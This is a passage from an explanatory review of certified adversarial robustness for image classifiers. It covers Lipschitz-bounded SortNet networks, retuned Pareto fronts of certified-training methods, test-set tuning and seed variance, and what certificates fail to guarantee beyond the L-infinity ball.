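SortNet leads AD-CERT by 4.55 points at 8/255 because its network cannot amplify L-infinity distances. If no input coordinate changes by more than epsilon, no logit can change by more than epsilon, whatever weights the network learns.

This is a special case of a Lipschitz bound. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never move more than L times as far as its inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known constant, state how large a ball such a network certifies. For L-infinity distances the radius is

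$$r(x) = \frac{f(x)[y] - \max_{i \neq y} f(x)[i]}{2L}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the true logit may fall by L·epsilon while another rises by the same amount. With L = 1 and a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, every margin at x has to exceed 0.063. Checking this takes one forward pass and needs no relaxation, branching or time limit.

An ordinary affine layer also has L = 1 if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1, and ReLU never increases a distance. But a neuron with many inputs then mostly computes an average. If it has 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.001 or −0.001, the differences between two ordinary images largely cancel. An attacker can still move the output by the full epsilon by aligning the perturbation with the signs of the weights. After several such layers, the margins between the class logits are too small to certify anything.

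A SortNet neuron keeps strong signals at full size. It adds a bias to each input, sorts the absolute values of the results from largest to smallest, and returns their weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights again add up to at most 1. If all the weight is on the first position, for example, the neuron returns the largest value unchanged.

Sorting does not amplify changes in the values, even when they alter the order. Let v be the k-th largest value. At least k values are v or more. If each value changes by at most epsilon, those k values are still at least v − epsilon, so the new k-th largest value is also at least v − epsilon. The same argument in the other direction shows that it is at most v + epsilon.

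SortNet probably does well at 8/255 because its intervals are narrow from the start. Branch and bound adds almost nothing at that radius, so a ReLU network has to learn weights that keep its intervals narrow through every layer, which restricts what else it can compute. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

At smaller radii, the restriction's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. SortNet's standard accuracy at 2/255 is about the same as IBP's and more than 11 points below AD-CERT's. At these radii, ReLU networks trained with combined losses can rely on the verifier for part of the proof, whereas SortNet has the same limit on amplification at every radius.

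Altstidl and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding images made by a generative model to the training data can further raise the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks. According to Le and Cao, the largest improvement in any of that paper's experiments was 3.95 points, so the gain for a particular network and radius may be much smaller. The improvement fits the argument that learning a robust boundary takes more examples than learning an accurate one. De Palma left generated data out of his experiments, and its effect on ReLU networks trained with combined losses could be different.

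### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Comparing one network from each method cannot show which method is best, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network belongs to a method's Pareto front if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

To find the fronts, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs for each method and benchmark. In each search, the results so far determined the next settings. Running branch and bound on every network would have taken too long, so during the searches they estimated certified accuracy with bounds that were faster to compute. They then ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the resulting fronts, skipping near-duplicates.

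The next table compares CTBench's networks with the ones Kaulen and colleagues selected from the new fronts to match them. Each cell again gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Data and radius | Method | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
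| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |

Earlier papers had clearly tuned some of these methods badly. At 2/255, new settings alone raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a 2019 method, by almost 9 points and its certified accuracy by almost 4. SABR improved even more on TinyImageNet, by 11.5 points in standard accuracy and 6.5 in certified accuracy. Comparing a well-tuned new method with published figures for older ones can easily make gains from tuning look like gains from the new loss.

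At 8/255, the certified accuracies of the retuned methods, including MTL-IBP, all lie between 34.26% and 35.35%, and plain IBP has the highest. All four methods contribute to the joint front at this radius, with IBP and CROWN-IBP ahead where standard accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and urge researchers to concentrate on these radii.

At the smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP share the joint front, with SABR generally better for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The advantage of distillation also appears smaller in comparison with these curves. Another retuned SABR network reaches 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255 without a teacher, close to CC-Dist's averages of 81.59% and 64.43%. Kaulen and colleagues did not retune CC-Dist or AD-CERT, which might improve as much as the older methods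 did.

The searches may also have missed better MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, so the true front there could lie higher than the published one. Among the MTL-IBP networks verified at that radius, the rank correlation between certified accuracy from fast bounds and from α,β-CROWN was only 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.98 at 8/255.

### Tuning on the test set

Like most earlier work, these searches chose settings by their accuracy on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic and followed it only to keep their results comparable. When someone tries hundreds of settings and keeps the best, some of those score well on the test images by luck and would do worse on new ones.

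To measure the effect of choosing settings on the test set, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images as a validation set and used the test set only for the final evaluation. Every front chosen this way was strictly worse than the one chosen on the test set at 2/255, and nearly every one was worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. Part of the gap may come from training on fewer images, unless the networks were retrained on the full training set afterwards.

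The problem affects most figures in this field, so it biases comparisons between methods less than it biases the absolute numbers. It still favours whoever tries the most settings. Kaulen and colleagues' 300 runs per method and benchmark gave them more chances at a high score than CTBench's grid search, so selection could explain some of the improvement from retuning. It could account for gains of a few tenths of a point, but not the 11-point gain for SABR on TinyImageNet.

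### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, stopping each once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

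The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified accuracies at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, so Le and Cao consider such results unconvincing.

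Their networks, however, were trained only with ordinary cross-entropy loss. This loss does not encourage tight bounds, so how easy a trained network is to verify depends largely on chance. The radius also makes the spread look large. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network that is slightly easier to verify than another gets many more certificates at 0.007. Certified training on MNIST uses radii at least 14 times as large.

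The variation is much smaller for networks with certified training. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most about half a point, so they treat only larger differences as real. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist are consistent with this. The 95% confidence intervals for average certified accuracy are ±0.24 points at 2/255, ±0.50 at 8/255 and ±0.21 on TinyImageNet.

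Le and Cao also asked whether a seed that scores well on some images scores well on others. They split their 100 images in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on the Mars images, which they take as a warning against picking the best seed. With 50 images in each half, though, chance alone can move a score by about 7 points, more than the typical spread between those networks, so a weak correlation is not surprising.

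Variation of half a point is still enough to make much of the recent ranking uncertain. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT improves on the best earlier ReLU network by 0.37 points on average across CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but give no spread over seeds. If two methods each vary by half a point, the difference between one run of each varies by about 0.7. The ReLU networks in the results table span 0.79 points at 8/255, so their order could easily change with new seeds. SortNet's lead at that radius is several times larger than this variation, as is the advantage of the combined losses over IBP at 2/255.

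## What a fixed prediction within the ball does not guarantee

A certificate is a proof about one network, one input, one radius and one norm. Further training changes the weights, so the input then needs a new proof. Most proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, so they can fail for the network as it runs, because floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes this fault in an existing certifier.

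### New inputs

Certified accuracy is a proportion of test images. It estimates how often certification would succeed on similar images, but it doesn't show whether the network is robust at a particular new image. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that standard results such as Hoeffding's inequality connect the measured proportion to the true one. With 95% confidence, the inequality puts the two within 1.4 percentage points of each other for 10,000 test images and within 6.1 points for 500. This requires that the test images are a random sample of what the network will meet and that nobody used them to choose the settings, and most published figures fail the second condition.

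A guarantee about a new input requires running the verifier on that input. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that returns the network's label if the proof succeeds, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. Suppose an attacker moves an original image x₀ by at most epsilon, and the system receives the result, x. Then x₀ lies in the ball around x, so a certificate at x proves that both images get the same label, even if the system never receives x₀.

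An attacker can still make the check fail, because the ball around x can reach 2·epsilon from x₀, while a certificate at x₀ covers only epsilon. If the input is a single number, x₀ is 0 and the network's label changes at 1.5·epsilon, then the network is robust at x₀. But if an attacker moves the input to epsilon, the system abstains, because the label is still correct there but changes within another 0.5·epsilon. Robustness at x₀ with radius 2·epsilon would prevent this if the verifier is complete, but training for twice the radius lowers accuracy.

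The check also has to be fast. Interval bounds are quick to compute, but at small radii many certificates depend on branch and bound, which can take minutes per image.

A certificate for an unlabelled input shows only that the prediction is constant within the ball, and Brau and colleagues point out that the network may be confidently wrong throughout it. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, so it does not measure how often certified predictions are wrong. At 8/255, the ReLU networks in the results table misclassify more than 40% of unperturbed images, so many wrong predictions could be certified.

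### When the right label changes inside the ball

Even a label that is correct at x may be wrong elsewhere in the ball. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball, but one step of their proof replaces the perturbed image's true label with the original image's. The theorem therefore assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

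Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that on MNIST a ball with a large radius can contain images with different correct labels. They looked for perturbations that change the label people give an image but not the network's prediction. A network that makes such errors has excess invariance. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label.

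Their program started from 100 random test digits. For each one, it applied small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to training images with a different label, and searched the results for an image close to the test digit in pixel values. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that image by at most epsilon. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

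| Radius | Alterations made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The jump between the two radii for handmade images makes sense because most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). At a radius of 0.3, someone can fade an old stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, so the old stroke is still much brighter. At a radius of 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two strokes look almost equally bright.

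Tramèr and colleagues then tested a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. It gave 96 of the program's 100 images their original label, but agreed with people on only 63. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time. These agreement rates equal 100% minus the success rates, so they mostly measure how often people still saw the original digit. Any network with a similar certified accuracy would do about as badly. The proof is mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not guarantee 87% accuracy by human judgement.

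They also compared other networks on the images whose labels people had changed. At a radius of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 51% of these images, and a network trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3 agreed on 16%. At a radius of 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. Few images passed the test at 0.3, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but every robust network agreed less often than the ordinary one at both radii.

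Ordinary testing does not reveal this fault because the test set does not contain the altered digits. MNIST has only centred, straightened digits with strong contrast, and its classes are so widely separated that the dataset does not show what people would see in images that fall between them.

A network can keep its prediction fixed within the ball by using features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. The first feature is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. The second feature is 1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up data its sign nearly always matches that of the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate and keeps its prediction at any radius below 1. But at a radius of 0.99, an attacker can move the input (0.5, 1) to (−0.49, 1), which changes the true label but not the prediction.

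### Whether a smaller radius avoids the problem

One reply is that an epsilon of 0.4 was too large. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that would make people label x differently. If epsilon is below ε*(x), people would give every point in the ball the same label as x, so a certified prediction that is correct at x is correct throughout the ball. This reply is a sound defence of individual certificates.

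It also seems to hold for the usual radii on colour photographs. In work that Tramèr and colleagues cite, fooling people reliably on CIFAR-10 took changes of 25/255, and making a cat in an ImageNet picture look like a shower curtain took 16/255. Neither result undermines certificates at 2/255 or 8/255. The standard MNIST radius of 0.3 is harder to defend, since about a quarter of the handmade alterations succeeded there. Networks with certified accuracies near 94% at that radius achieve them partly by ignoring visible changes of digit.

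Tramèr and colleagues argue that a smaller radius does not remove the underlying conflict, because pixel distance does not match human judgement. They show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both at the same Euclidean distance from the original. One version replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other only adds faint noise. A radius large enough to cover the noisy image also covers the pineapple, and a smaller radius covers neither image.

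Choosing a separate radius for each image does not help with this, because both versions are perturbations of the same photograph. It would help when images differ in how easily their labels change, but it requires knowing ε*(x). The distance to the nearest training image of another class may be too large, because a closer class-changing image may exist outside the training set. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks same-class images closer than others is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need only one labelled example per class to classify everything correctly.

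They also report that training even at small radii can make networks less accurate outside the ball. They trained networks with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the altered digits. The networks agreed with people less often as the training radius grew, and even those trained below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse on alterations of 0.3 or more. This is good evidence that robust training teaches the wrong invariances on MNIST, but it does not contradict any certificate at 0.2, because those alterations lie outside its ball. The networks were trained with attacks, so interval training could have a larger or smaller effect.

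Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning take it far outside the L-infinity ball. Rotating a digit slightly, for example, can move the edge of a stroke by one pixel, which turns some pixels from black to white. The certificate does not cover the rotated image, and any robustness to the rotation would be an incidental effect of training.

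The guarantee may not hold throughout a ball in another norm, because that ball can extend outside the L-infinity ball. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 moves an image an L2 (Euclidean) distance of about 1.74. An attacker limited to an L2 distance of 0.5 can still leave the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 by changing a single value by half the pixel range.

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured how much certified robustness carries over from one norm to others. They trained the standard seven-layer network with SABR for the L-infinity ball, then tried to certify it for all three norms. The table gives certified accuracy, with the radius in brackets.

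| Data | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.1% (0.3) | 69.6% (1.0) | 38.9% (2.0) | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% (8/255) | 6.0% (0.5) | 3.8% (1.0) | 3.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 19.4% (1/255) | 19.4% (36/255) | 12.9% (72/255) | 12.9% |

On CIFAR-10, very little provable robustness carries over from the L-infinity ball to other norms, but training can recover much of what is lost. The paper's best method for training from scratch on CIFAR-10 computes an interval loss for the L-infinity ball and another for the L2 ball, trains on the larger of the two losses, and adds a penalty that keeps the two sets of bounds similar. It certified 26.3% of the images for all three norms, and lost only about two points each in standard accuracy and L-infinity certified accuracy.

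L-infinity training carried over better to rotations. The CIFAR-10 network trained only for L-infinity was provably correct on 27.8% of images for every rotation of up to 10 degrees, more than half of the 51.8% it classified correctly without perturbation. Rotations vary only in angle, so an image has far fewer rotated versions than points in its ball. Results were much worse when an attacker could replace a 2 × 2 patch of pixels. The same kind of network then had a certified accuracy of 68.9% on MNIST and 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

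*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of non-adversarial corruption that none had seen in training. It measured ordinary accuracy on the corrupted digits as a share of accuracy on clean ones. Compared with standard training, certified training helped greatly with some corruptions and did considerable harm with others. It helped with digits reduced to their edges, but both certified and adversarial training did poorly on changes in brightness. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better, so certified accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network will handle such corruptions.

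### The dispute over practical worth

Mangal and colleagues, citing papers by Gilmer and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues, report two criticisms of the norm-bounded attacker model. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small, and they rarely control every pixel, as the model assumes. Known attacks on physical objects fit this description. People have fooled face recognition with patterned glasses and used stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, much like the patches for which the CIFAR-10 network had no certificates.

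Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in a small ball is a minimum requirement, because a network that fails under changes people cannot see is unlikely to be safe against larger ones. The argument is convincing where the ball contains only harmless changes, as it seems to at 2/255. It fails for MNIST at 0.4, where a classifier that agreed with people would have to change its label inside the ball and would therefore lose certified accuracy.

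They also argue that methods developed for norm balls extend to other changes, since one can bound the angle of a rotation instead. This is a stronger argument for the research than for any existing network. Jiang and colleagues used a verifier for rotations, which shows that such proofs are possible, but someone has to define each kind of change in advance.

Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use instead of the L-infinity ball. A second neural network could judge similarity, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker could fool it along with the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that this difficulty may make pursuing robustness in norm balls futile as a way to stop arbitrary adversarial examples.

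The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Mangal and colleagues claim a guarantee only against attackers confined to the ball. No attack within the ball, including any devised later, can change a certified prediction. This guarantee is useful when an attacker can alter a system's inputs only slightly, especially if the system can pass uncertified inputs to a person. Mangal and colleagues concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that many deploy models they know to be vulnerable.
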